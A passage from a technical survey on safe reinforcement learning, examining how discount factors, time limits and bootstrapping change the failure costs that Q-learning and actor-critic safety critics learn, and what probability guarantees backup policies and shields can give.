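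Visits are often spread unevenly, and the learned cost can then take almost any value. The table below gives the cost that a learner with γ = 1 assigns to rolling on at the entrance. In the last row, the robot nearly always rolls on during training.

| Episode length and starting points | Value of q along the road | Learned cost of rolling on |
|---|---|---|
| T = 50, always at the entrance | 1 at the last cell reached, 0 before it | 0 |
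| T = 100, always at the entrance | 0 | 1 |
| T = 100, evenly over the entrance and the 99 cells before it | 1/100 at the entrance, rising to 1/41 near the drop | 0.4 |
| T = 50, evenly over the whole road and the 49 cells before it | 1/50 | 0.298 |

In the first two rows, the learned cost equals the finite-horizon cost with H = T. Because the robot always starts in the same place, its position on the road determines how much time is left, so a table indexed by position is enough.

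In the third row, the robot can reach the entrance at any step from 0 to 99. It falls before the time-out only if it arrives by step 39, which accounts for 40 of the 100 possible arrival times. The learned cost of 0.4 is an average over these times, whereas the true finite-horizon cost for any one of them is either 0 or 1. The rough formula, with an extra discount of 0.99 at every cell, would give 0.547.

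In the last row, where H = 50, the finite-horizon cost of rolling on is 0 because no 50-step episode that passes the entrance ever reaches the drop. But some episodes start near the drop and end in a fall, and others start further back and reach the cells where those began. Bootstrapping carries the cost of the fall back from one set of episodes to the other, so the learner assigns a cost of 0.298 to rolling on and swerves, even though rolling on is better under the finite sum. Pardo and colleagues describe the same effect for rewards, as values leaking to states from which the goal is out of reach. The leak happens to be useful for safety here, but it means the learner isn't optimising the written objective.

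The extra discount also changes as the policy changes. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent that stays in its initial state for the whole episode observes a 1/T chance per step of the episode ending there, and that chance falls to zero if the agent always leaves immediately. Deep Q-learning reuses experience that earlier policies left in a buffer, so it averages over time-outs that its current policy would not encounter.

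Dropping the bootstrap term at the time limit also assigns the same target to a robot one step from the edge and a robot standing safely on the kerb.

### Bootstrapping through the time-out

The second option is to keep the bootstrap term at a time-out and drop it only after a crash. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping and recommend it when the time limit exists only to vary the training experience. Every step that isn't a crash has the target c + γ min Q(s′, a′), so T no longer appears in the equation. The fixed point is again the infinite discounted cost, which is 0.547 for rolling on at γ = 0.99.

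The time limit still determines which states are visited in training. Suppose T is 50 and every episode starts at the entrance. The robot gets no further than the cell 50 steps down the road. It bootstraps from that cell's entry, which keeps its initial value because no episode continues from there. The learned cost of rolling on is γ⁵⁰ times that initial value. If the table started at zero, the learned cost is zero, which wrongly implies that the road is safe. With a neural network, the network's extrapolation would replace the initial value. Pardo and colleagues therefore advise starting episodes from widely varied states.

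### Setting γ to 1

If discounting is the problem, an obvious fix is to set γ to 1 and keep bootstrapping through time-outs. The equation becomes

Q(s, a) = E[c + min Q(s′, a′)]

Without discounting, the expected total cost that Q-learning estimates can be infinite if costs recur. If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, the expected total is the probability of ever crashing, which is finite. If a robot is stuck against a barrier and incurs a cost of 1 on every step forever, its Q-table entry would have to satisfy Q = 1 + Q. No finite number does, so repeated updates raise the entry without limit. Even with recurring costs, the total stays finite if every policy reaches a terminal state in finite expected time.

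Even when the total is finite, the equation may have more than one solution. Once the robot is safely on the kerb, it stays there at no cost, so the kerb's entry only has to satisfy Q = Q, which any number does. If the engineer starts the whole table at 1 to be cautious, the kerb's entry stays at 1 for ever. Swerving then has a learned cost of 0.05 + 0.95 × 1 = 1, the same as rolling on. A table that starts at zero gives the right answer, 0.05 for swerving and 1 for rolling on. Without the contraction, the initial guess can decide the result. With γ = 0.99, the kerb's entry would have to satisfy Q = 0.99Q, which forces it to 0.

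Undiscounted learning on tasks that never end has a related difficulty. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) studies Q-learning for the long-run average reward per step. One of its two algorithms finds the correct Q-table only up to an unknown constant added to every entry. The constant doesn't change which action has the highest value, but it would affect a shield that compares the entries with a fixed risk threshold.

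### Adding the time left to the state

The most direct fix is to include the number of steps left in the state. Each step then reduces that number from h to h−1, and the episode terminates at 0. Ordinary Q-learning on these larger states gives the finite-horizon optimum, and γ can be set to 1 because no episode lasts more than H steps. Pardo and colleagues do this for a neural network by adding one input, the remaining time scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the time limit never changes, elapsed time works as well.

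Storing a separate value for each number of steps left makes a Q-table H times larger. With H = 100, a problem with 10,000 state-action pairs needs a million entries. Each observed step updates only the entry for the time left at that step, so the learner may also need up to 100 times as much data. Harada (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, pointed out that this fails to use what is already known about the problem. The time left always falls by one per step, and the environment behaves the same way with 37 steps left as with 38. A neural network can generalise across times, but it has to learn this structure from data.

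The engineer also has to decide when a backup policy's clock starts. If the clock counts down to the end of the mission, the policy has less and less incentive to avoid harm that would occur after the mission ends. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot with such a clock, and it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. If the clock starts when the backup policy takes over, it runs out H steps later, and someone has to specify what the robot does then.

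### One table per depth

The alternative is to keep H separate tables and update all of them from every observed step:

Qₕ(s, a) ← Qₕ(s, a) + η [c + min Qₕ₋₁(s′, a′) − Qₕ(s, a)] for h = 1, 2, …, H

In Harada's method, Q_T-learning, each time the robot sees what follows an action, it learns something about that action for every possible amount of time left. Adding time as a plain input doesn't allow this. The method needs costs and transitions that don't depend on time, and Pardo and colleagues say they didn't use it because they wanted to allow both to change. Garcia and Ndiaye (1998), in *A Learning Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Finite-Horizon*, proposed a similar method, Q_H-learning. VP and Bhatnagar later proved that their own version converges to the optimal tables with probability 1, even when costs and transitions differ from one stage to the next, though the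 learner then needs samples from every stage.

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea for neural networks, mainly for stability. Temporal-difference methods are the family of bootstrapping methods that includes Q-learning. In the standard version, a network's estimates feed into its own targets. Errors can grow through this loop when the learner combines bootstrapping with function approximation (such as a neural network) and trains on data from a different policy. Using one estimate per depth removes the loop, because Q₁ learns from observed costs alone, Q₂ learns from Q₁ once Q₁ has settled, and so on up to H.

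Baird's counterexample is a seven-state problem in which every reward is zero but the weights of standard temporal-difference learning diverge. With a horizon of 100, the fixed-horizon method consistently converged to the correct values on this problem over 1,000 runs. On a simulated lunar landing task, a network with a separate output for each of 64 depths improved more steadily than a standard deep Q-network, which diverged immediately at γ = 1. The depths shared most of their weights, which the stability argument doesn't cover, but training remained stable. *Explorations in the Foundations of Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, 2024) extended the methods.

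Memory and computation both grow in proportion to H. De Asis and colleagues show how to reduce both when the policy is fixed. The learner adds up n observed costs before it bootstraps, so it needs only every nth depth, and the work per step falls from H operations to n − 1 + H/n. For H = 100 and n = 10, that is 19 operations instead of 100. This does not work for learning the best policy, because the best action can differ at each depth and must be computed at all of them. A safety critic could therefore use the shortcut to evaluate a fixed backup policy, but the shortcut could not be used to train that policy.

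Work since 2025 keeps a separate value estimate for each step. *ReversedQ* (2026), a method for speeding up Q-learning in finite episodes, gives every step its own policy and value function. *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies backward induction to recorded data, using neural networks instead of tables. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the discount factor change over time and proves that an optimal policy can choose actions based on the time and state. A sum of H rewards is a special case, with a discount factor of 1 on the first H−1 transitions and 0 on the next.

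### Re-planning with a fixed horizon

A policy can also look H steps ahead, take the first action of the best plan, and then look H steps ahead again from the next state. It uses the Qₕ table with h = H at every step instead of moving on to the tables for shorter horizons. Control engineers call this receding-horizon control. De Asis and colleagues' agents also choose actions from the estimate with the longest horizon.

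Re-planning produces a stationary policy and prevents reckless behaviour at the end of a mission. If a robot re-plans with H = 100 and reaches the closed road at step 50, its plan covers steps 50 to 149. This includes the fall at step 110, so the robot swerves.

With H = 50, the robot still goes over the edge. At the entrance, it plans over steps 0 to 49, where rolling on has no penalty and swerving has a penalty of 0.05, so it rolls on. It re-plans at every step, but the fall at step 60 is outside its planning window until step 11. By then, rolling on is the only available action, so re-planning can't prevent the fall.

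If the robot could swerve anywhere along the road, the short horizon would do no harm. The robot would roll until the drop came within the horizon, then swerve before the edge with the same risk of 0.05. So H has to cover the time from the last chance to avoid the failure to the failure itself, which is 61 steps in the original example. This is why Thomas and colleagues, and Goodall and Belardinelli in *RECREG*, assume that the consequences of an unsafe choice appear within H* steps.

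A shorter horizon can still give better results when the estimates are noisy. De Asis and colleagues built a maze in which a random action replaces the agent's own action 75% of the time. The best policy takes about 62 steps on average, but a horizon of 16 steps worked considerably better than one of 32 or 48. A horizon of 8 was too short. Unlike a robot on the closed road, the agent in that maze can always turn back, and it receives a reward of −1 for every step.

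The table compares the methods for a problem with N state-action pairs.

| Method | Entries stored | Entries updated per observed step | What the policy minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | N | 1 | Discounted cost |
| Time left in the state | H × N | 1 | Finite-horizon cost |
| One table per depth, chosen by steps left | H × N | H | Finite-horizon cost |
| One table per depth, always the deepest | H × N to learn, N to run | H | Cost of the next H steps, re-planned at every step |

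### The same mismatch in actor-critic methods

Many safe reinforcement learning systems train a second network, the actor, to choose actions instead of reading them from a table of Q-values. They use the Q-function or value function, the critic, to evaluate the actor's choices. In these systems too, the update often doesn't match the written objective.

If the objective is a discounted return, the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the actor's parameters θ. Each step t contributes

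γᵗ × Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. To reduce a cost, the actor moves the opposite way. The critic's Q-value discounts what happens after step t, and the outer weight γᵗ discounts step t itself, because it is t steps from the start. Most implementations keep the discount in the Q-value but drop the outer weight. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed eight well-known algorithms, including the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimisation). All eight implementations leave out the outer weight, but only one of the papers acknowledges the omission.

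Nota and Thomas prove that the resulting update is not, in general, the gradient of any objective. In their two-state example, an agent receives a reward of 1 only if it takes the right action in the first state and then in the second. The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ control the two choices. If the update were a gradient, the derivative of its first component with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to θ₁, but without the outer weight, one is γ times the other.

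In one constructed example, the usual update finds the worst policy. One parameter controls every choice, and γ is 0. Compared with the alternative, the better action gains 2 immediately in the first state, loses 4 immediately in the second, and gains 200 one step after that. The correct discounted update counts only the first state, so it learns the better action. The usual update gives both states full weight, but its critic leaves out the later 200, so the loss of 4 outweighs the gain of 2. The resulting policy has a total return of −99, when +99 was available, and is also the worst possible policy under the discounted objective.

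The failure depends on the two states sharing a parameter. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the policy has separate parameters for each state, the update without γᵗ still reaches the best discounted return, under standard conditions and when every state is a possible starting point. This makes sense because, under discounting, the best action in a state is the same whenever the agent gets there, and giving the state more weight only makes the agent learn that action sooner. For policies with shared parameters, the paper bounds the error in the update direction by a constant times 1−γ, but the constant depends on the task and can be large.

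If the real objective is the undiscounted return, the outer weight is 1 and the error comes from the discounted critic. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) likewise treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted one.

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, asked why the mismatch works so well in practice. They trained PPO on simulated robots, first with the undiscounted return as the goal. A critic with γ below 1 was always best, and γ = 1 usually hurt performance. Discounting makes the critic's targets less noisy, but they suspected that long-range predictions are also harder for a network to represent. To separate the two effects, they used fixed-horizon critics, because changing the horizon H changes how many steps of reward the critic predicts without scaling down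 the noise. A horizon shorter than the full episode usually worked best, which suggests that representation does matter. When they trained the network to predict returns for all 1,024 horizons at once, regardless of which one the actor used, the longest horizon was almost always among the best.

Zhang and colleagues then took the discounted return as the goal and restored the missing γᵗ. Ordinary PPO still outperformed the corrected version in 8 of 12 tasks, each a combination of a simulated robot and a discount factor. At γ = 0.95, the correction gives step 60 a weight of 0.046 and step 100 a weight of 0.006, so the actor hardly learns from the later part of an episode. Zhang and colleagues argue that those steps mainly help the network to learn useful features. To test this, they flipped the sign of the reward once γᵗ had fallen below 0.05, so that training on the later steps would reinforce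 the wrong behaviour. The corrected version then performed much better than ordinary PPO in 10 of the 12 tasks.

Another argument for leaving out the outer weight is that a shield may hand control to a backup policy at any moment, and a policy that has barely trained on step 100 is of little use if it takes over then. But even without the outer weight, the critic still discounts future costs. At γ = 0.95, an accurate critic gives rolling on the lower cost, so at the entrance to the closed road both versions of the update push the actor towards the drop.

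## Objectives that rank policies by the probability of ever failing

The robot will swerve at the entrance to the closed road only if the objective counts a fall at step 60 as heavily as a fall at step 0. The probability of ever failing does this. Setting γ to 1 targets that probability directly, but the update is then no longer a contraction, and training may not correct a badly chosen starting table. Researchers have therefore looked for objectives that keep some discounting so that learning still works, but without changing which policy ranks as safer.

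### Raising γ towards 1

If a failure ends the run, a policy's discounted cost is the average of γᵀ, where T is the time of failure, and this average rises to the probability of ever failing as γ approaches 1. With finitely many states and actions, minimizing the discounted cost also minimizes this probability once γ is close enough to 1. Blackwell (1962) proved in *Discrete Dynamic Programming* that some stationary policy is optimal for every γ between some threshold and 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell optimal.

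A finite problem has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and the cost of each one from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two different ratios can be equal at only finitely many values of γ, so the order of the policies stays fixed above the largest of these values below 1. Since each policy's cost tends to its failure probability as γ approaches 1, the policy with the lowest cost in that range also has the lowest failure probability.

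Blackwell optimality also breaks ties between policies that are equally likely to fail, by favoring the one that fails later on average. For γ close to 1, γᵀ is roughly 1 − (1−γ)T, where T is the time of failure, so each step of delay slightly lowers the discounted cost of a failure.

For the robot, the crossing is at γ = 0.05^(1/60), or about 0.951, where the two actions tie. More generally, if one action fails immediately with probability p and the other fails at step n with a larger probability q, the crossing is at γ = (p/q)^(1/n).

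| Immediate risk of swerving | Risk of rolling on | γ above which swerving wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1, at step 60 | 0.951 |
| 0.5 | 1, at step 60 | 0.989 |
| 0.05 | 1, at step 600 | 0.995 |
| 0.05 | 0.06, at step 60 | 0.997 |

An engineer can't compute this threshold without knowing how likely each policy is to fail and when, which is what training is supposed to find out. The last row shows that a near-tie pushes the threshold towards 1 even when the failure is close. Raising γ until the behaviour stops changing is a reasonable check, but it only shows no crossing among the values tried. The theorem also needs a finite problem. If the robot can meet closed roads of any length, for every γ below 1 some road is long enough that the robot will roll to the edge.

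A high γ also makes learning slower and less accurate. The number of sweeps needed to reduce the initial error to one per cent rises from 459 at γ = 0.99 to about 46,000 at γ = 0.9999. Small systematic errors also build up. If the critic's target for standing on the kerb is always 0.001 too high, the kerb's entry settles at 0.001/(1−γ). This is 0.1 at γ = 0.99, twice the true risk of swerving, and 1 at γ = 0.999. A γ high enough to give the right ranking in theory can therefore make the critic too inaccurate to produce that ranking.

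### Discounting visits instead of time

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, instead proposed applying the discount only at certain states. Their tasks are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "keep visiting the yellow and red zones, and never enter the blue one". Software translates the rule into an automaton, a state machine that tracks progress during a run. Some of its states are accepting, and a run satisfies the rule if it visits accepting states infinitely often.

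The agent earns 1 on every visit to an accepting state. The reward at step t has the weight

Γ(t) = γ(0) × γ(1) × … × γ(t−1), with Γ(0) = 1,

where γ(i) equals γ if the automaton is in an accepting state at step i, and 1 otherwise. The first visit is therefore worth 1, the second γ and the third γ², however many steps pass between them. A run that satisfies the rule earns exactly 1/(1−γ).

In their example, ordinary discounting can make an agent prefer a gamble to a safe action that always satisfies the rule. The safe action leads with certainty to a loop that visits an accepting state on every second step. The gamble leads with probability α to a loop that visits one on every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The discounted return is 1/(1−γ²) for the safe action and α/(1−γ) for the gamble. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.95, the returns are 10.3 and 12.

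Voloshin and colleagues write that the gamble wins at every γ once α is above 1/2, but by their own formula it wins only if α is greater than 1/(1+γ). With α = 0.6, any γ below 2/3 gives the right choice. But no single positive γ is right for every α, and raising γ widens the range of α for which the choice is wrong. This is consistent with the result for the robot. The robot's failure happens at most once, so a γ near 1 recovers a probability. Here the reward recurs, so a γ near 1 recovers the long-run rate of visits, which is 1/2 for the safe action and α on average for the gamble. Eventual discounting gives the safe action a return of 1/(1−γ) and the gamble a return of α/(1−γ), so the safe action wins at any γ.

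Eventual discounting isn't always exact, because a run can visit accepting states several times and then break the rule. A run with k visits earns (1−γᵏ)/(1−γ), and if k is large this is almost as much as a successful run earns. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the best policy under eventual discounting falls short of the highest possible probability of success by at most

2 × log(1/γ) × O,

where log is the natural logarithm and O is the largest expected number of accepting visits, over all policies, on runs that don't satisfy the rule. With O = 10, the bound is 0.2 at γ = 0.99 and 0.02 at γ = 0.999. With O = 1,000 and γ = 0.999 it is 2, which says nothing about a difference between two probabilities. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because failed runs can only push a policy's score up, and their own inequalities give half the bound.

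In a finite problem, O is finite, so a high enough γ makes the bound as small as desired. With infinitely many policies, O can be infinite, in which case some policies behave well for an arbitrarily long time before they fail. Voloshin and colleagues suspect that no method can rule out such policies without strong assumptions about the environment.

### Every failure costs the same

For a backup policy, Goodall and Belardinelli turn this scheme around. The designated states are now the failure states, the agent pays a cost instead of earning a reward, and a run that enters a failure state stays there for good. The cost is 1 on entry and 1 on every later step, and the discount applies only after entry. The total for a failed run is

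1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ),

whether the failure comes at step 0 or step 60,000. A run that never fails costs 0. Averaging over all runs gives

expected cost = Pr[the system ever fails] / (1−γ).

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest expected cost also has the lowest probability of ever failing. One sentence in the paper's main text states this backwards, but the proof in its appendix is clear. The result holds from every starting state, so for any risk threshold ε, this policy has the largest set of states from which the chance of failure is below ε.

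The approximation error in the bound of Voloshin and colleagues came from runs that visited designated states without counting as successes. Here, a single visit to a failure state counts as a failure, so the ranking is exact for any γ below 1, and γ changes only the scale. At γ = 0.95, the penalty is 1 for swerving and 20 for rolling on. At γ = 0.99, the penalties are 5 and 100. A shield has to multiply the critic's output by 1−γ before comparing it with a probability threshold.

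The same method covers rules that depend on past events. In one experiment with the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine that picks up a diver has to surface within 30 steps. The game screen doesn't show how much time is left, so Goodall and Belardinelli use an automaton with about 30 states to count the steps. In the theory, the automaton's state is added to the environment's state. Breaking the rule then means reaching a failure state, and a stationary policy on the enlarged states is enough.

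More states usually slow learning, but the automaton's rules are known in advance, so Voloshin and colleagues can reuse experience. From one observed move, they work out what would have happened to the automaton from each of its states and train on all of these cases, much as Harada's method does with the time left. The extra data sped up learning in every environment except a simulated car on a circular track. The comparison runs also used eventual discounting, so these experiments test only the reuse of data, and the case for eventual discounting as an objective rests on the proofs.

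### The price in convergence

The update for a backup policy under eventual discounting has the target

c + γ(s′) min Q(s′, a′),

where γ(s′) is γ if s′ is a failure state and 1 otherwise. Outside the failure states nothing shrinks the errors, so this update has the same weakness as ordinary Q-learning with γ = 1.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the table still converges to the right values if every entry starts at zero, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate decays suitably. They also assume that the problem contains at least one safe region where a run can remain forever. Their proof treats the task as a stochastic shortest-path problem, in which costs add up without discounting until the run reaches an end state.

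The proof also claims that the equation has only one solution between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The kerb is a counterexample, since any number in that range satisfies its equation. The conclusion still holds because the table starts at zero. If some policy is certain to keep the robot safe when it starts in a given state, the entry for that policy's action stays at 0, because the lowest entry in each next state is also 0. From any other state, the robot eventually reaches either a failure or one of these safe states, whatever it does, so standard shortest-path results apply to those other states.

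A neural network lacks this protection. It rarely outputs exactly zero everywhere at the start, and each update for one state shifts its estimates for others. If the estimate for the kerb rises, its target rises too, and nothing corrects the error. One remedy is to identify some states that are certain to be safe forever and end the episode there with no further cost, which fixes their value at 0. This requires some knowledge of the system because, although a failure always shows up in finite time, no finite amount of driving can show that a state is safe forever.

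### When failure is certain

If every action leads to failure, they all have the same cost under eventual discounting, so the objective does not favor the action that fails latest. At distance 3 and speed 3, for example, the car from the background section crashes whatever it does. It hits the obstacle at step 1 at a speed of 1 if it brakes, and at step 0 at a speed of 4 if it accelerates. Both actions cost 1/(1−γ), so the choice depends on how the code breaks ties. Ordinary discounting with γ = 0.9 gives braking a cost of 0.9 and accelerating a cost of 1, so the car brakes.

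Braking is better here mainly because the crash is less violent, and a cost that grows with impact speed would capture that directly. Delaying the crash also helps because the pedestrian may step aside, an operator may intervene, or the model may be wrong that the crash is unavoidable. If the chance of rescue is the same at every step, whatever the system does, a rescue acts like a mission ending at a random time. Ordinary discounting is then the right objective, with 1−γ equal to the chance of rescue per step, a quantity the engineer can try to measure.

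Delaying failure isn't always good. A lorry with failed brakes, for example, may reach a town if it stays on the road longer. An engineer who wants delay only as a tie-breaker can train a second critic to estimate the time to failure, and use its estimates only when several actions have nearly the same failure probability. In a finite problem, this reproduces the preference of a Blackwell-optimal policy without a γ close to 1.

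### The worst moment of a run

Control engineers often describe safety by a margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive in safe states and negative after a failure. A run is safe if its smallest margin is positive. The safety value of a state is then the largest worst-case margin that any policy can achieve from there. Writing g(s) for the margin in state s, this value satisfies

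V(s) = min{ g(s), max V(s′) },

where the maximum is over the available actions and s′ is the state that each one leads to. No sum over time appears, so a collision in an hour counts as much as one in a second.

This equation has too many solutions. If V is the same number everywhere, and that number is no larger than the smallest margin in the problem, both sides are equal. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced a discounted version:

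V(s) = (1−γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max V(s′) }

The next state's value now has a weight of at most γ, so the update is a contraction with exactly one fixed point, which Q-learning can estimate. As γ approaches 1, the fixed point approaches the true worst-case margin.

For γ below 1, the discounted value is never lower than the true one, because it mixes in the current margin, which can't be smaller than the worst margin still to come. In a problem without randomness, failure is therefore unavoidable from any state with a negative value, but a state with a positive value may still be unsafe. Suppose the margin is 1 on the closed road and −1 after the fall. If the robot is n moves from falling and can't leave the road, its value is 1 − 2γⁿ. At the entrance n is 61, because the fall happens on the move at step 60. The value there is −0.08 at γ = 0.99, but 0.91 at γ = 0.95, even though the fall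 is unavoidable. The sign is right only if γ is above about 0.989.

If the margin can only be 1 or −1, this value equals 1 minus twice an ordinary discounted cost, so only the scale differs. Graded margins are more useful because a critic trained on the distance to the drop can learn from near misses, long before the robot has fallen often enough to estimate the probability of a fall.

Graded margins also have a drawback. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* notes that in related methods, which must reach a target as well as avoid failure, the critic depends on the scale and shape of the margin function, not just on whether the run succeeds. It adds that stable training required starting from a standard objective and gradually raising the discount factor.

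When outcomes are random, the average worst margin can also rank policies differently from the failure probability. Suppose one manoeuvre always keeps the robot at least 1 metre from the edge, while another keeps it at least 3 metres away with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it 1 metre over the edge. The average worst margins are 1 and 2.6 metres, so the second manoeuvre scores higher even though it fails one time in ten.

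### When nothing is random

Ordinary discounting causes much less of a problem when the system is deterministic. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* trains a backup policy to reach a base set, a small region around a resting point where a simple controller can provably keep the system. The policy earns a reward only when it first reaches the base set without having failed, so its discounted value is γᴺ if it arrives safely after N steps and 0 otherwise.

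The paper builds the set of recoverable states backwards, starting with the base set and repeatedly adding every safe state from which some action leads into the set so far. This construction doesn't use the discount factor γ. If a state is added in round n, the best policy needs n steps to reach the base set from there, and the state's optimal value is γⁿ. An action has a positive optimal value exactly when the system can still recover after taking it, so changing γ doesn't change which actions are recoverable.

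For the car, let the base set be all states where it has stopped short of the obstacle. At distance 12 and speed 3, it can brake at once and stop after 3 steps, coast once and stop after 4, or accelerate once and stop after 5. With γ = 0.95, the values are 0.857, 0.815 and 0.774. All three actions are safe, but discounting gives a higher value to those that stop the car sooner. At distance 4, braking still has a value of 0.857, but coasting and accelerating have a value of 0 for any γ.

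The preference for speed is deliberate, because the method counts a state as safe only if the backup policy can reach the base set within a fixed time. A faster policy therefore makes more states count as safe. For a simulated flying robot, the learned backup policy recovered from 84% of the relevant test states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed controller, but this test did not compare discount factors. A separate test on a simulated vehicle is closer to the theory. With a longer time limit, the learned policy recovered from 98% of the states from which recovery was possible, on the slice of the state space that the researchers checked.

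This result does not hold when outcomes are random, because a faster recovery can then make up for a lower probability of success. In the example of the two routes to a safe bay, the certain route ranks higher only if γ is above 0.985. Without randomness, the probability of success is either 0 or 1, and a faster recovery cannot make up for a probability of 0. Randomness also means that a positive value shows only that recovery is possible, even if its probability is one in a million.

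### Thresholds on an undiscounted probability

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) conclude in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a safety probability must not be discounted, even if the reward is. The closed-road example supports this conclusion. The robot is certain to fall, but its discounted cost at γ = 0.95 is 0.046, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 would allow it to roll on. The exception is a mission that ends at random at the rate that γ implies.

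One objective is to find a single deterministic policy that, in every state, takes the action with the highest return among those whose failure probability is at most a threshold θ. If no action qualifies, the policy takes the one with the lowest failure probability. Simple learning methods can switch back and forth forever when used to find such a policy.

Their example has two cells between a failure state on the left and a goal on the right. In the first cell, the agent chooses left or right, then moves that way with probability p and the opposite way otherwise. In the second cell, it has no choice and reaches the goal with probability 1−p or returns to the first cell with probability p. Every move has a cost of 1, so minimizing cost favors short episodes. With p = 0.7, the probabilities of failure from the first cell are as follows.

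| Action now | If the policy later chooses left | If the policy later chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.886 | 0.824 |
| Right | 0.734 | 0.588 |

Let the maximum allowed failure probability θ be 0.85, and suppose the policy currently goes right. Going left once has a failure probability of 0.824, which is allowed, and it ends the episode sooner, so the policy switches to left. But always going left has a failure probability of 0.886, which is not allowed, so the policy switches back to right. Going left once is then allowed again, and the cycle repeats.

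Discounting the probability wouldn't stop this cycle. At γ = 0.95, the two values for going left become 0.864 and 0.802, which are still on opposite sides of the threshold. The cycle arises because the safety of an action depends on the later policy, which in turn depends on which actions count as safe. A backup policy that only minimises failure isn't affected by the reward for going left, so it settles on going right.

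Lee and colleagues stop the cycle with recursive constraints, which require an action to have met the threshold in every round so far. Going left misses the threshold in the second round, so the policy goes right from then on. But a learner's early estimates can be badly wrong, and it could permanently rule out an action by mistake. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2023), in *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning*, address this by replacing the rounds with look-ahead lengths. An action's estimated probability of failure must meet the threshold within 1 step, within 2 steps, and so on up to N, and the estimates are designed not to understate the risk. They also define an update that is provably stable but produces cautious policies, and a less cautious heuristic that is stable on the two-cell example.

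A separate backup policy also removes the cycle. But if the shield calculates risk as though the backup policy takes over after the proposed action, going left always has a failure probability of 0.824, so the shield always allows it. A task policy that always goes left from the first cell then passes every check, yet fails with probability 0.886. Each check is correct, but the risks from repeated visits add up, which is why Goodall and Belardinelli divide the total risk budget among the steps of a run.

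## What a backup policy can guarantee: the proofs

An objective only ranks policies, so even the best backup policy may fail often. A guarantee is an upper limit on the probability of failure over a stated period, under stated assumptions. Some researchers derive this limit from a discounted cost, and others from a look-ahead check over a fixed number of steps. Extending either limit beyond the near future requires an extra assumption.

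### From a discounted value to a probability

Suppose a shield approves an action because an accurate safety critic gives it a discounted cost of at most ε. If a failure can happen only once, at step T, that cost is E[γᵀ]. Every run that fails within the next H steps has T ≤ H−1 and contributes at least γᴴ⁻¹ to the average. All other runs contribute at least 0. Therefore

ε ≥ E[γᵀ] ≥ γᴴ⁻¹ × Pr[T ≤ H−1],

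which gives

Pr[failure within H steps] ≤ ε/γᴴ⁻¹.

With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the limit is 2.7% at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.95 the formula gives 1.6, which is useless as a limit because no probability exceeds 1. We can't tighten the formula without knowing more about when failures happen. For example, at γ = 0.99, an action that can fail only at step 99, with probability 2.7%, has a discounted cost of 0.01.

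| γ | Limit on failure within 100 steps, ε = 0.01 | Longest period with a limit below 1 | ε needed for a 1% limit over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 90 steps | 0.00006 |
| 0.99 | 2.7% | 459 steps | 0.0037 |
| 0.999 | 1.1% | 4,603 steps | 0.0091 |

For any γ below 1, γᴴ⁻¹ approaches zero as H grows, so no positive threshold on a discounted value limits the probability of ever failing.

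Papers on safety critics have not always distinguished the two quantities. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) write that their critic estimates the "true probability" of a future failure. Their formula is a discounted sum up to a final step T, but their update doesn't contain T, so the trained critic estimates the infinite-horizon discounted cost. They introduce the discount to limit how far back the failure signal travels. Thananjeyan and colleagues, whose critic in *Recovery RL* follows this one, describe the same quantity more carefully. They call it a discounted probability and note that it becomes a plain probability only at γ = 1. Because they assign the cost one step later, to the unsafe state, their limit is ε/γᴴ, which is 2.73% in the example instead of 2.70%.

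Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned γ to between 0.5 and 0.85, far from 1, and the threshold ε to between 0.05 and 0.35, depending on the task. In a simulated maze with γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.15, a perfect critic would limit the probability of hitting a wall within two steps to 60%, and would give no limit for three steps. Across all their tasks, the limit stops applying after two to eight steps. They kept γ low because at high values the critic flagged so many states as risky that safe and unsafe actions became hard to tell apart. The shield still reduced violations in their experiments, but the critic's threshold doesn't guarantee that reduction, and they leave formal guarantees to future work.

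### A budget for discounted cost

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) proves a guarantee about the discounted cost itself. The agent tracks a budget for the discounted cost it may still incur on average. At each step, the task policy proposes a probability and a share of the budget for each action. The shield raises any share below the critic's estimate of the lowest cost achievable after that action. If the average share then exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the backup action.

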